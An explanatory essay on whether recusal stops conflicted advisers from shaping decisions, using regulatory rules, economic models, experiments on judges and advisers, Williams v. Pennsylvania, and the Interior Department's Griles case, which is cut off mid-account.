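# Whether recusal alone keeps conflicted advisers from influencing decisions

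## What recusal is and what it leaves in place

Recusal is the usual remedy when someone who helps make official decisions has a private stake in one of them. The person takes no part in that decision but carries on with the rest of the job. The practice began in courts, for judges with an interest in a case, and governments, expert panels and company boards have since adopted it.

Suppose an adviser to an agency that approves heart monitors owns shares in a company that makes them. When that company's monitor comes up for approval, she leaves the room and does not vote. But two years earlier she helped write the accuracy test that every monitor must pass, and next year she will help revise it. She may have done all of this honestly, but someone who knows only that she left the room cannot tell how much she influenced the decision.

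### Conflicts of interest and the remedies for them

A conflict of interest is a private interest or second loyalty that could bias a person's judgement in a duty they owe. Having a conflict is not the same as having done wrong. The OECD (2003), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, says in guidelines still in force that once a private interest has in fact compromised an official's work, the right term is misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* quotes a similar definition from medicine, based on the risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The interest need not be financial, and the OECD also counts family ties and affiliations.

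People disagree about how broadly to define a conflict of interest. NICE (2018), the British body that writes guidance for the National Health Service, treats a clear published opinion on the topic as an interest that committee members must declare. Richard Klingler, a lawyer who voted against the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommendation *Recusal Rules for Administrative Adjudicators* (2018), wanted agencies to make clear that their recusal rules do not cover positions on policy. He argued that officials are supposed to have policies and carry them out. The adviser with the shares is an easier case because she has a conflict on either view. The rest of this discussion calls her a conflicted adviser, meaning someone with a conflict of interest whose advice reaches the people who decide, whether or not she has a vote. The deciders are the people who make the decision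 after she has stepped aside.

The standard remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, disqualification and divestiture, which American officials colloquially call the "three-D" method (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Disclosure informs other people of the interest but leaves both the interest and the adviser in place, and the OECD warns that a declaration does not in itself resolve anything. Divestiture removes the interest, as when an adviser sells her shares. Resigning from an outside post likewise removes a second loyalty, while resigning from the agency removes the adviser. Disqualification, or recusal, is narrower than any of these removals. The adviser gives up one decision but keeps her shares and her job, so the conflict remains afterward.

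*Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements* (Potts, 1999) uses "recusal" to mean refraining from participation in an official act. Potts, who then directed the US Office of Government Ethics, noted that officials also used the word for the intention to refrain, the promise, the announcement and even the paperwork. For example, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that its new board member Paul Christiano, who also advises the US government, "will recuse himself" from certain government work, that was a promise. Recusal in Potts's sense takes no power away from the employee, who could still act and has to choose not to.

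Partial exclusion and waivers restrict a conflicted member less than recusal does, while an information screen adds a further restriction. Under partial exclusion, the member may supply information or join the discussion but may not vote or draft the conclusion. A waiver is official permission to take part despite the conflict. Potts describes one version, in which a US agency can authorise an employee to work on a matter even though a reasonable outsider might question the employee's impartiality. An information screen is an enforced ban on communication about a matter between the recused person and those working on it. Recusal does not automatically include a screen. The OECD's guidelines list recusal and restricted access to information as separate options, and so do training slides from the OECD (2026).

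The adviser's work two years ago was general guidance, which is advice on standards, thresholds, methods, priorities or staffing that names no company or case but affects many. Recusal rules often don't cover it. The main US federal rule, for instance, applies only to a "particular matter", one focused on specific parties or on a discrete, identifiable class of them.

### One decision from start to finish

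Advisers can influence the approval of a heart monitor at seven points: the setting of criteria, the choice of agenda and staff, briefings between colleagues, the committee's meeting, its questions to experts, its vote, and the later review of the result. Recusal limits influence most during the meeting, less before and after it, and hardly at all when the criteria are set.

Suppose the company's monitor is accurate on patients lying still and inaccurate on patients who are walking. A test with few walking patients favours the monitor without naming the company. The adviser's later recusal does not change this, because she wrote the test earlier, in a different proceeding. Some rules do cover earlier decisions. The FPPC, California's Fair Political Practices Commission, treats two decisions as "inextricably interrelated" when the result of one will effectively determine, affirm, nullify or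 alter the result of the other. This prevents an official from splitting a decision in two and taking part only in the convenient half. Whether an accuracy test would meet that standard depends on how far it determines the later decision. A pass mark set just below the score that the company's monitor already achieves probably comes close, but a general preference for larger trials does not.

Recusal only partly removes an official's influence over agenda and staff. Potts counts supervising subordinates who work on a matter as participation that may require recusal, and he wants a substitute supervisor for them. But in the model letter attached to his memorandum, the recused employee tells her boss which subordinate she has "instructed" to handle the matter in her place, and the substitute supervisor serves for that matter only. The boss may object and name someone from outside the employee's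 chain of command. If the boss says nothing, the employee has picked the person who decides, and that person still reports to her on everything else.

Rules in many places formally bar a recused adviser from briefing colleagues beforehand. Potts includes preliminary discussions among the things that can amount to participation. California's FPPC went into more detail in *Determining When a Public Official is Using or Attempting to Use His/Her Official Position* (2015), which covered contact with any member, officer, employee or consultant of the agency for the purpose of influencing the decision. That rule is broad, but it still depends on the adviser's purpose and on somebody noticing a conversation in a corridor. It also would not obviously cover a talk the adviser gave last spring, before the company had applied, on why readings from walking patients are unreliable.

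A conflicted member can affect a discussion just by being in the room, since colleagues may soften what they say about a company in front of someone who owns part of it. NICE normally sends a member with a direct financial interest in the topic out of the room for that item. The OECD's wording is looser because it offers abstaining from the vote and withdrawing from the discussion as alternatives, so an official could abstain but stay in the room.

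Organisations disagree most about whether conflicted advisers may answer questions. Partial exclusion deliberately allows it. The UK NSC, which advises on national screening programmes, gives the example of someone who takes part in a study of treatments for a condition, without payment or benefits in kind. Their knowledge is useful in discussion but might also sway them, so they may speak but not take part in the decision. In exceptional circumstances, NICE lets even a financially interested member stay to answer specific questions if nobody else has the expertise. By contrast, under California's current regulation, the FPPC's *Making, Participating in Making, or Using or Attempting to Use Official Position*, an official can be participating in a decision by giving information or an opinion in order to affect it, just as by making a recommendation. That seems right, because an answer from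 the only person who knows the subject may affect the decision more than a vote would.

Every version of recusal bars the adviser from voting, unless she receives a waiver. If the company appeals, she should stay out of the appeal too, because it concerns the same case. ACUS suggests that a reviewer's greater authority could justify stricter standards about the appearance of bias. Next year's revision of the accuracy test is again general guidance, so she can take part. If she has read the file on the company's monitor by then, she will know exactly where the monitor performed poorly.

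### Views going out, information coming in

That last possibility creates a risk that confidential information will reach the adviser, such as a rival's trial data or the agency's doubts about a product before investors hear of them. Most people who ask for a recusal are worried instead that the adviser's views will sway the decision. A leak can do harm even if she has no effect on the decision, and she could abstain scrupulously and still read every paper. Keeping the file from her, in turn, would not remove any influence she may have had on her colleagues' thinking over the years.

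A screen can guard against either danger. Withholding papers limits the information that reaches a recused member. NICE says it may be appropriate to keep confidential meeting papers from an excluded member, especially when that person could benefit from them. Under the January 2022 policy of ACOBA, the British committee that advised on the jobs former ministers and officials could take, the secretariat removed a recused member from the email chain and the shared drive, and the member had to delete anything that arrived by mistake. An FPPC (2015) text barred a recused official from knowingly obtaining a recording of the discussion or any other nonpublic information about the decision.

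To keep the adviser's views from reaching the people around her, those people must be restricted as well. CNA, an insurer that advises law firms, says one aim of a screen is to keep employees working on the matter from communicating about it with the disqualified lawyer. Law firms chiefly fear that the lawyer will pass on a former client's secrets, so their screens hold back facts more than opinions, but in both cases the concern is what the excluded person tells colleagues. The law firm Hinshaw writes in *The California Lawyers Association Ethics Committee Provides Guidance* that the screen should protect the confidences of the clients on both sides.

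A screen is only a promise unless it is enforced. The California Lawyers Association (2023) points to physical and operational separation, limits on access to the file, telling the firm the screen's terms, penalties for breaking them, and monitoring. According to Hinshaw's summary of the same opinion, a screen comes too late if the screened person has already given material information to people working on the matter.

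That condition is hard to apply to general guidance. A screen around the heart-monitor case stops the adviser from talking to the deciders while they work on it, but it doesn't remove what she wrote two years earlier into the test they are using. To keep that out, the agency would have had to screen her from writing the test or have someone without her interest review it afterwards.

### The case for relying on recusal

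Recusal is popular for good reasons, despite the many openings it leaves for influence. It is less disruptive than the alternatives. Divestment may cost the adviser money, and resignation deprives the agency of the adviser, whereas recusal requires only one absence and a substitute. It is also visible. Anyone can check whether an official was in the room, though not whether she set her shares aside in her own mind. ACOBA recorded each recusal in a footnote to the advice letter, where both the applicant and the public could read it. When the chair had stepped aside, his name still appeared at the bottom of the letter, with a statement that the committee had reached its advice without him. Visibility matters because, as ACUS describes it, recusal is meant both to give the parties an impartial decider and to give the public grounds for confidence that they had one.

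The strongest argument against strict recusal rules is that they can exclude needed expertise. People who know a subject well tend to have worked in it, and NICE observes that for some new medical technologies, the number of experts is very small and the specialty has collaborated closely with industry. Barring all of them from any involvement would leave the committee without the knowledge it needs. The OECD adds that too strict an approach may deter people from seeking public office, and ACUS would allow more flexible standards about appearances for agencies with few available adjudicators. ACOBA warned its members against stepping aside too readily. For example, having sat on a parliamentary committee with an applicant was not a reason to step aside.

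A defender of recusal can argue for leaving general guidance open to conflicted advisers, because expertise is worth most there. Every maker of heart monitors must meet the accuracy test, so rivals of the adviser's company have a motive to complain if the test favors it, and she was presumably one of several people who wrote it. How reassuring this is depends on how many others worked on the test, whether they understood it as well as she did, and whether the rivals ever saw a draft. A recusal notice rarely includes these facts.

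Even defenders of recusal accept that it suits occasional conflicts better than constant ones. The OECD recommends recusal when a conflict is unlikely to recur often, and reassignment of duties when it is likely to continue. Potts describes an employee whose shares in a company were harmless until the company began doing so much business with the government that he repeatedly had to abstain from matters critical to his job. NICE will not appoint a committee member whose specific interests would probably exclude them from more than half of the committee's discussions. Its example is a cardiologist, proposed for a guideline on high blood pressure, whose broad research portfolio is funded mainly by drug companies that pay him directly.

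## How someone who takes no part in a decision can still shape it

A cardiologist who leaves the room for half of a committee's discussions probably still knows more about blood pressure than most of the members who stay. They may have learned part of the subject from him, and they may be applying a standard he helped write. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who signs whatever her best-informed subordinate gives her has formal authority but little real authority. Recusal ends the cardiologist's formal part in one decision, but its effect on his real authority depends on what he and the remaining members each know.

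### Who knows what

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick at random. The subordinate investigates and, with probability e, learns what every project would be worth to both of them. Otherwise he learns nothing. The boss also investigates, learns the same facts with probability E, and always makes the final decision. If she knows the facts, she picks her favourite project whatever he recommends. If only he knows them, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because it is at least as good for her as doing nothing and she can't improve on it by guessing. If neither knows them, she carries out no project.

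The same model applies when the boss is a decider and the subordinate is an adviser who has no vote. The adviser's recommendation prevails when he knows the facts and the decider doesn't. If the decider learns the facts with probability E and the adviser independently learns them with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.3 and e = 0.8, that is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the adviser controls the outcome more than half of the time without any right to decide it. The decider acts on her own knowledge with probability 0.3, and in the remaining 0.14 neither knows enough to act.

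That may be harmless if the two of them want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of the decider's best possible benefit that she can expect when the adviser's favourite goes ahead. If her best benefit is B, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, before subtracting the cost of her own research. With the numbers above, that is about 80% of B when α = 0.9 and 58% when α = 0.5. A conflict of interest lowers α but need not change the 0.56, since each of them still knows as much as before.

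A decider who trusts her adviser less has more reason to do her own research, and in the model she does more. If she doubles E to 0.6, the adviser's figure falls from 0.56 to 0.32. But research takes time, and Aghion and Tirole show that bosses who are overloaded or in a hurry check less. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they became involved only when the documents arrived. A committee that receives a thick file a week before its meeting is in much the same position.

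Real decision-makers are often less passive than the model's boss. Aghion and Tirole admit in a footnote that her passivity follows from their assumption that the adviser's preferred option is never worse for her than doing nothing. If one of the serious options would harm her and she can verify the adviser's evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that option out. An agency does roughly this when it puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

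If the adviser recuses himself from one case and an information screen is in place, the probability that his recommendation prevails in that case falls from 0.56 to zero. If a less expert substitute takes over, with e = 0.5, the substitute's recommendation prevails with probability 0.35, and the chance that nobody knows enough rises from 0.14 to 0.35. The decision is then more independent but less well informed. Without the screen, the adviser keeps some of his influence because he can still talk to the decider or the substitute.

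The rules for such cases come from a separate decision, made on another day, with its own E and e. Stepping aside from the case changes neither number. The adviser's share may even be larger in the decision about rules, because fewer people can judge a test method than can judge whether a product passed it. With E = 0.1 and e unchanged, his advice on the method prevails with probability 0.72, and the method then applies to every later case.

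These probabilities are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires or counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, though that count may miss proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest finding out which people in the organisation others try to win over. For a conflicted adviser, that might mean looking at whom companies ask for meetings.

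### A limit on a hazard test

In an invented example, an agency tests AI models by sending them dangerous requests and recording the share they fulfil, so a lower score is safer. One developer's model scores 18%. Two years earlier, when the agency wrote its general guidance, most staff leaned towards failing any model above 15%. An adviser who owned shares in the developer argued for a limit of 20%, and the agency adopted it.

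When the model comes up for approval, the adviser recuses himself, and everyone obeys the screen the agency sets up. The model passes because its 18% is below the 20% limit he advised, but it would have failed under the 15% limit. His advice therefore determines the result even though he takes no part in the approval.

The example assumes that his argument made the difference between 15% and 20%, that the deciders apply the limit mechanically, and that the score would have been 18% either way. But the agency might have chosen 20% without him, the deciders might have discretion to reject a model that passes, and the developer might have worked harder on safety if the limit had been 15%. If the people who wrote the guidance depended on him as heavily as the decider did in the calculation above, his number had a 0.56 chance of becoming the limit, so his advice raised the chance of approval from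 zero to 0.56, and his recusal from the case did not lower it.

The 20% limit helps only models that score between 15% and 20%, because all others get the same result under either limit. So what the adviser knew at the time matters a great deal. His conflict was direct if he had seen early results from the developer and expected a score in the high teens. If nobody could have predicted the score, he was backing a general preference that might as easily have helped a rival. He may still have been right to prefer 20%, since a stricter limit can keep useful products off the market.

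### One vote among five

Advisers can also persuade committee members directly. If five members decide by simple majority and each independently favours approval with probability 0.4, the probability that at least three vote yes is 0.317. If a conflicted adviser who always votes yes takes one of the five seats, approval needs only two yes votes from the other four members, which happens with probability 0.525. The adviser's vote raises the probability of approval by about 21 percentage points.

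He then recuses himself, and a neutral member takes his seat. If he had influenced nobody, the probability of approval would return to 0.317. But suppose he spent the previous year arguing that the committee was too strict, and as a result each of the five voters, including the new member, favours approval with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4. The committee then approves with probability 0.5, so his earlier persuasion raised the probability by 18 percentage points, nearly as much as his vote would have.

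Before the recusal, he would have had both a vote and influence over the other members. If he votes yes and the other four each have a 0.5 probability of doing so, the committee approves with probability 0.688. Replacing him lowers that to 0.5, about halfway back to the 0.317 expected without his vote or influence.

I chose nothing subtle here: the result depends on how much people listened to him.

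If persuasion moves each member only from 0.4 to 0.45, the result is 0.407, a gain of less than half that from the vote. If the newcomer never heard the adviser and stays at 0.4 while the others are at 0.5, the result is 0.463. The calculation also assumes that members decide independently, which people who have listened to the same colleague for a year probably don't.

Leaving the adviser's seat empty also affects the outcome. If nobody replaces him, three of the remaining four members must vote yes, and the probability of approval is 0.313 even after all his persuasion, almost exactly what it was at the start. The empty seat offsets his persuasion only by accident, because an absent member has the same effect as a no vote. If he had wanted a rejection, the empty seat would have made one more likely.

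### Discounting advice from someone with a stake

If the adviser's colleagues know about his shares, they can allow for them in both examples, but they have to get the size of the allowance right. Suppose the adviser in the hazard-test example privately thinks 15% is the right limit and recommends 20%. His colleagues suspect some exaggeration and lower the limit to 18%. A model that scores exactly 18% still passes, although it would fail at 15%.

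Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well people make such allowances. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and some of the estimators knew which. Estimators generally discounted the biased advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate once they had disclosed their conflict, and they also had a strategic reason to do so, to offset the discount they expected. If the hazard-test adviser expects his colleagues to take off two points, he can ask for 22%.

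In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that both motives can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments by other laboratories, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection has merit. A colleague who owns the shares may also sincerely believe in the 20% limit, in which case there is no lie for the committee to detect.

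In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but gave their advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A government adviser on technical standards seldom faces that kind of competition, though he may still care about his long-term reputation among colleagues.

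The 2005 coin-jar experiment bears on recusal only indirectly, because nobody in it stepped aside. Still, colleagues learn of a conflict from a recusal notice, much as they do from a disclosure. The notice might also leave the adviser feeling freer to push his views on general guidance, but that is a guess. Unlike the people guessing at coins, a committee can ask a second expert who owns no shares.

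### Trying to ignore what one has heard

If a colleague briefed decision-makers before recusing himself, they may have to disregard the briefing entirely rather than just discount it. Judges face a similar task when they hear evidence they are legally barred from using. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested whether judges can do this.

The researchers recruited 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences and gave them written cases to decide. For each case, some judges read a version with the forbidden information and others read a version without it. All of them then decided the same question. In several cases, the judges who saw the information had to rule first on whether it was admissible, and of these judges, the main comparison includes only those who excluded it.

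| Forbidden information | Ruling | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's $175,000 settlement demand | Mean damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's $10 million settlement demand | Mean damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging talk with his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
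| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | Found good grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement demands had a large effect, although the judges had a written reminder that such demands are not evidence. The averages overstate the effect somewhat, because a few very large awards raise them. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

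Judges who excluded the tape of the lawyer's conversation may differ from those who admitted it, so comparing only the first group with the whole control group could mislead. Counting all 36 judges who heard the tape avoids this problem, and 10 of them (28%) found for the plaintiff, so selection doesn't explain the drop. The evidence on the old fraud convictions is weaker because their effect fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

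The judges did very well in the last two cases, where the differences were small and not statistically significant. But the samples could easily have missed a modest effect. For the police search, Wistrich and colleagues calculated an 87% chance of detecting a true gap of 30 points but only about a 20% chance of detecting a gap of 10.

It is unclear why judges managed to ignore forbidden information in those two cases. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains it, because the judges had just as much reason to respect the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer. They suggest that forbidden information had more influence where a higher court was unlikely to overturn the ruling, but say they need more data to be sure. If they are right, self-control is a poor safeguard for general guidance, because advice on priorities or staffing rarely faces anything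 like an appeal.

It is plausible that the judges could have ignored the plaintiff's admission to his lawyer that he had no case, but chose not to because they wanted a just result. That explanation is much less plausible for the settlement demands. As Wistrich and colleagues point out, it is hard to see what idea of justice would lead a judge to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. However, the cases were hypothetical, and real trials give judges far more detail and more motivation to follow the rules.

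Some of the judges seem to have recognised the problem. Several wrote on the questionnaire that they would recuse themselves after hearing the lawyer's tape, and one drew an extra box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work, so that one judge handles settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. An agency could similarly have one official collect a conflicted adviser's views and another make the decision.

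Studies of mock jurors support the same conclusion. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review of these studies, which found that forbidden evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction was less effective if the judge gave no reason for it.

The judges had every reason to think the forbidden evidence was true, whereas people may have reason to doubt a conflicted colleague's opinion. Earlier research that Wistrich and colleagues review suggests that people are better at ignoring information once its credibility has been questioned. A known shareholding might raise that doubt and so help recusal work, but only for views that colleagues still remember as his. After two years, everyone in the office may simply believe an argument about walking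 patients or dangerous requests, without remembering that it came from him. Swedish research on medical grants offers evidence on such influence outside the laboratory.

### The judge whose vote was not needed

The US Supreme Court considered how a judge can influence a case beyond voting on it in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). Terrance Williams was on death row for a murder committed in Philadelphia in 1984. Ronald Castille, then the city's district attorney, had personally approved his office's request to seek the death penalty. Decades later, a state court found that the prosecution had withheld evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice.

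Williams asked Castille to step aside, but Castille refused and took part in the case. The court reinstated the death sentence, and enough of his colleagues agreed that it would have done so without his vote. Although Castille did not recuse himself, the case is relevant here because the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge who should have stepped aside can taint a ruling even when his vote did not change the result.

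The Court held, by five votes to three, that Williams was entitled to have the ruling set aside without proving that Castille had changed another judge's mind. Justice Kennedy wrote that Castille's significant personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision created an unconstitutional risk of bias. He also rejected the argument that Castille's participation did no harm because his vote wasn't needed. Judges deliberate in private, so an outsider can't find out whether one of them swayed the rest. A lopsided vote is poor evidence that he didn't, since he may have persuaded the others.

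Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justice Alito, dissented on an earlier step in the argument, whether Castille had prejudged the case. Castille had decided in the 1980s whether to seek the death penalty. His court later had to decide whether Williams could bring a new claim about withheld evidence so late. Roberts thought these were different questions and that Castille had not prejudged the second by answering the first. He added that Castille might still have been wrong to sit, but that the states should settle that through their own rules. Justice Thomas dissented separately, arguing that the later proceeding was legally distinct from the original prosecution, so Castille had not acted as prosecutor and judge in the same case.

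The dissenters disagreed with the majority about when an earlier role counts as part of the present case. Neither dissent relies on the idea that a judge influences a court only through his vote. Recusal rules raise the same question when an adviser has helped set general guidance that is later applied to a particular case. Someone who thinks like Roberts would say that choosing a 20% limit and applying it to one model are different questions, while someone who thinks like Kennedy would ask how large a part the adviser played in choosing the limit and how important that choice was.

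The Court presumed influence because nobody could measure it, and that reasoning is strongest when deliberations are secret. Published transcripts give outsiders more evidence of how a committee's members influenced each other. But recounting a drug advisory committee's votes without its conflicted members doesn't undo whatever influence they had on the others before the vote. Kennedy faced a similar problem in choosing a remedy, because some of Castille's former colleagues might rehear the case after having already deliberated with him. Kennedy replied that an imperfect remedy was better than none, and that without Castille they might explore arguments they had felt unable to raise the first time.

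### What the deciders lose

Excluding the adviser has a drawback, as the substitute with e = 0.5 illustrated. How serious it is depends on how much the adviser would have told the deciders. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows the truth, the decider doesn't, and both know exactly how far their preferences differ. The adviser can send any message he likes, but the decider can't verify it.

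Suppose the right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser always wants a number 10 points higher than the decider does. He can't credibly report the exact answer, because the decider would expect him to inflate it. He can credibly report only whether the answer is below or above 30. The decider then chooses the middle of that range, either 15 or 65. If the answer is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from both. He prefers 15 when the answer is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so he has no reason to misreport the range.

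The decider here corrects for the bias perfectly, so her choices are right on average, but she still loses detail. Her typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is about 18 points, compared with 29 without advice, so the biased adviser is well worth hearing. If his preference differs from hers by 25 points or more, however, he can't credibly tell her anything, and she loses nothing by excluding him.

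Aghion and Tirole reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They ask when a subordinate will share background facts that make it easier for his boss to do her own research. He benefits if she then picks something he likes, but he loses the chance to steer her. In their model, he shares the facts only if he expects her free choice to give him more than a fraction e of his best possible benefit. For the adviser with e = 0.8, that is more than 80% of what he would get by choosing for himself. An adviser with a large stake in one company's approval probably expects much less than that, so he would have kept the most useful facts to himself anyway.

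The argument that recusal loses expertise is therefore strongest for advisers with mild conflicts, and it is stronger for opinions than for facts that others can check. If an adviser knows that heart monitors fail on walking patients, he can hand over the trial data before he leaves, and the people deciding can read it without him.

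## The US federal rule and the Griles case

In the US government, even handing over that trial data could be risky for an adviser who owned shares in the company. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests, and giving advice can count as participation. The law applies to temporary advisers as well as permanent staff. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) sets out the details in regulations, which are available online in the eCFR.

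Section 208 covers some general guidance, such as safety standards for a single industry, but not broad policy. J. Steven Griles, the Interior Department's second-ranking official in the early 2000s, relied on that distinction when a colleague at another agency questioned his role in a gas-drilling plan that interested his former lobbying clients.

### When an official must step aside

Section 208 applies only when an official participates personally and substantially in a particular matter. The official must also know about the financial interest, and the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on it.

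"Personal" means direct, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. "Substantial" means significant to the matter, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. Approving one critical step can qualify, even though many minor contributions may not. Knowing about the matter or running the office that handles it is not enough. An adviser without a vote can still break the law by making a recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, section 208 limits real authority as well as formal authority, but only within the one matter.

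An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the decision to the interest, and predictable if the possibility is real rather than speculative. The amount of money doesn't matter. The eCFR gives the example of an employee at the National Library of Medicine who is asked to join a panel evaluating bids for a computer search system. If a company that she and her spouse mostly own has submitted a bid, she can't serve without a waiver. If only a competitor has bid, she can serve, because OGE regards any effect on her own company as at most indirect and speculative. OGE's position is lenient, since a large federal contract could strengthen the competitor in its other business.

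### A contract, a safety rule and a tax change

Suppose an official owns shares in a haulage company. She may not help decide whether the company wins a government contract, because a contract is a particular matter with specific parties. She also may not help write safety standards for trucks on interstate highways. The standards name no company, but the eCFR lists them as a particular matter because they focus on a discrete and identifiable class, and lawyers call this a particular matter of general applicability. But she may help change how businesses calculate depreciation, the yearly tax deduction for equipment as it wears out, because that affects a large and diverse group.

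The tax change could easily be worth more to her company than the contract. Suppose the company spends $50 million on trucks, pays tax at 21% and earns 5% a year on its money. Deducting the whole cost after one year, instead of in five equal yearly deductions, would make the tax savings worth about $0.9 million more in today's money. She could work on the tax change but would have to stay out of a contract that earned the company $100,000, because the rule depends on whom the decision focuses on, not how much the official stands to gain.

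The law draws the line there because a ban that covered tax policy would leave few people to write it. Almost every official pays tax, and many own shares. But the line also brings more general guidance under section 208 than its critics might expect. The accuracy test for heart monitors and the 20% limit on the hazard test each govern one kind of product. If the advisers behind them had been federal employees and had owned the shares at the time, section 208 would probably have barred them from that work too. It would not have stopped them from advising on how the agency recruits its scientists.

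Government lawyers have disagreed about when a matter is too broad for section 208 to cover. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the section applied to any discrete or identifiable decision, including rule-making, even one with a rather broad impact. OGE later went further, advising that the section also covered general policy deliberations whenever they would have a direct and predictable effect on an employee's finances. Contrary to that advice, the current regulation excludes broad policy options directed to a large and diverse group.

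A separate impartiality rule covers loyalties that don't involve the official's own money. It applies when a reasonable person would question an official's impartiality because of a personal or business relationship, but in its standard form it covers only particular matters involving specific parties. The eCFR gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration employee whose spouse works for a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The spouse owns no shares, and the approval won't affect the spouse's salary or job, so section 208 doesn't apply. The employee must still follow the impartiality procedure before working on the approval.

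Without a waiver or an exemption, the two rules give these results for the haulage company:

| Decision | Official owns shares in the company | Official's spouse works there, with no financial stake in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract with the company | Must recuse | Must resolve the impartiality question first |
| Safety standards for all trucks | Must recuse | Can normally take part |
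| Depreciation rules for all businesses | Can take part | Can take part |

The word "normally" is there because the impartiality rule also covers other circumstances that might raise doubts about an employee's impartiality. OGE's summary of its 1998 letter *"Personal and Substantial" as Modifier of "Participation"* notes that circumstances may justify keeping an employee out of a matter altogether, even if the employee's participation would not be personal and substantial. But someone has to raise the concern, and often it is the employee.

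### Outside boards and waivers

Section 208 treats some other parties' financial interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job, and any organisation that the official serves as a director, trustee, officer or employee.

The rule applies even to unpaid directors. In one of OGE's examples, an employee of the Department of Education sits without pay on the board of a charity called Kinder World, which applies for a grant. The employee has nothing to gain, but must stay out of the review because the grant would affect the charity's finances. The rule could therefore apply to a government adviser such as Paul Christiano through his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if he owned no shares.

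Section 208's list does not include former clients or former employers. If a lobbyist joins the government after twenty years of arguing for coal companies, section 208 treats him as having no stake in their success unless he still has a financial tie to them. Only the impartiality rule, or a promise he makes when he takes the job, keeps him from working on matters that involve them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* (2014) explains that federal law does not generally require officials to sell assets that create a conflict of interest, although some agencies ban particular holdings. OGE also exempts interests that it considers too remote or inconsequential to matter. For other interests, an official needs an individual waiver to work on matters that affect them.

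An employee must get a waiver before performing the official acts. For an ordinary employee, the person responsible for the appointment must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. *Individual Waivers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, says the waiver should also describe the interest, the matter, the employee's role and any limits on it. Statements about the employee's good character don't count. This is sensible because honest people also have conflicts of interest, and a supervisor is unlikely to describe a valued colleague as dishonest.

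*Disqualifying financial interests*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a waiver for an outside expert on a federal advisory committee if the appointing official certifies that the need for the expert's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Expertise can therefore outweigh a large shareholding for a committee member, but not for an ordinary employee. For both kinds of waiver, the agency should consult OGE beforehand when practicable and must send it a copy afterwards.

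### Griles and his former clients

Griles lobbied for natural-resource companies before he joined the Interior Department under Secretary Gale Norton in 2001. When he left his lobbying firm, it agreed to pay him more than $1 million in four yearly instalments. City Ethics' *Wise Words on the Importance of Neutral Ethics Advice* (2010) quotes the agreement he signed when he took the government job. In it, he promised to recuse himself from any particular matter with specific parties in which a former client was a party or represented one. His recusals also covered clients of Marc Himmelstein, his former business partner.

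Those words matched the impartiality rule and were narrower than section 208. For instance, they barred Griles from working on a drilling permit for a former client, but not from working on a new safety rule for every coal mine in the country.

In April 2002, Griles wrote to and telephoned Linda Fisher, the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), urging her to delay releasing the EPA's critique of an Interior plan. The plan was to develop coal-bed methane, a natural gas found in coal seams, in Wyoming. At least three of Griles's former clients were involved in the development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior's Deputy Cleared of Most Ethics Charges*.

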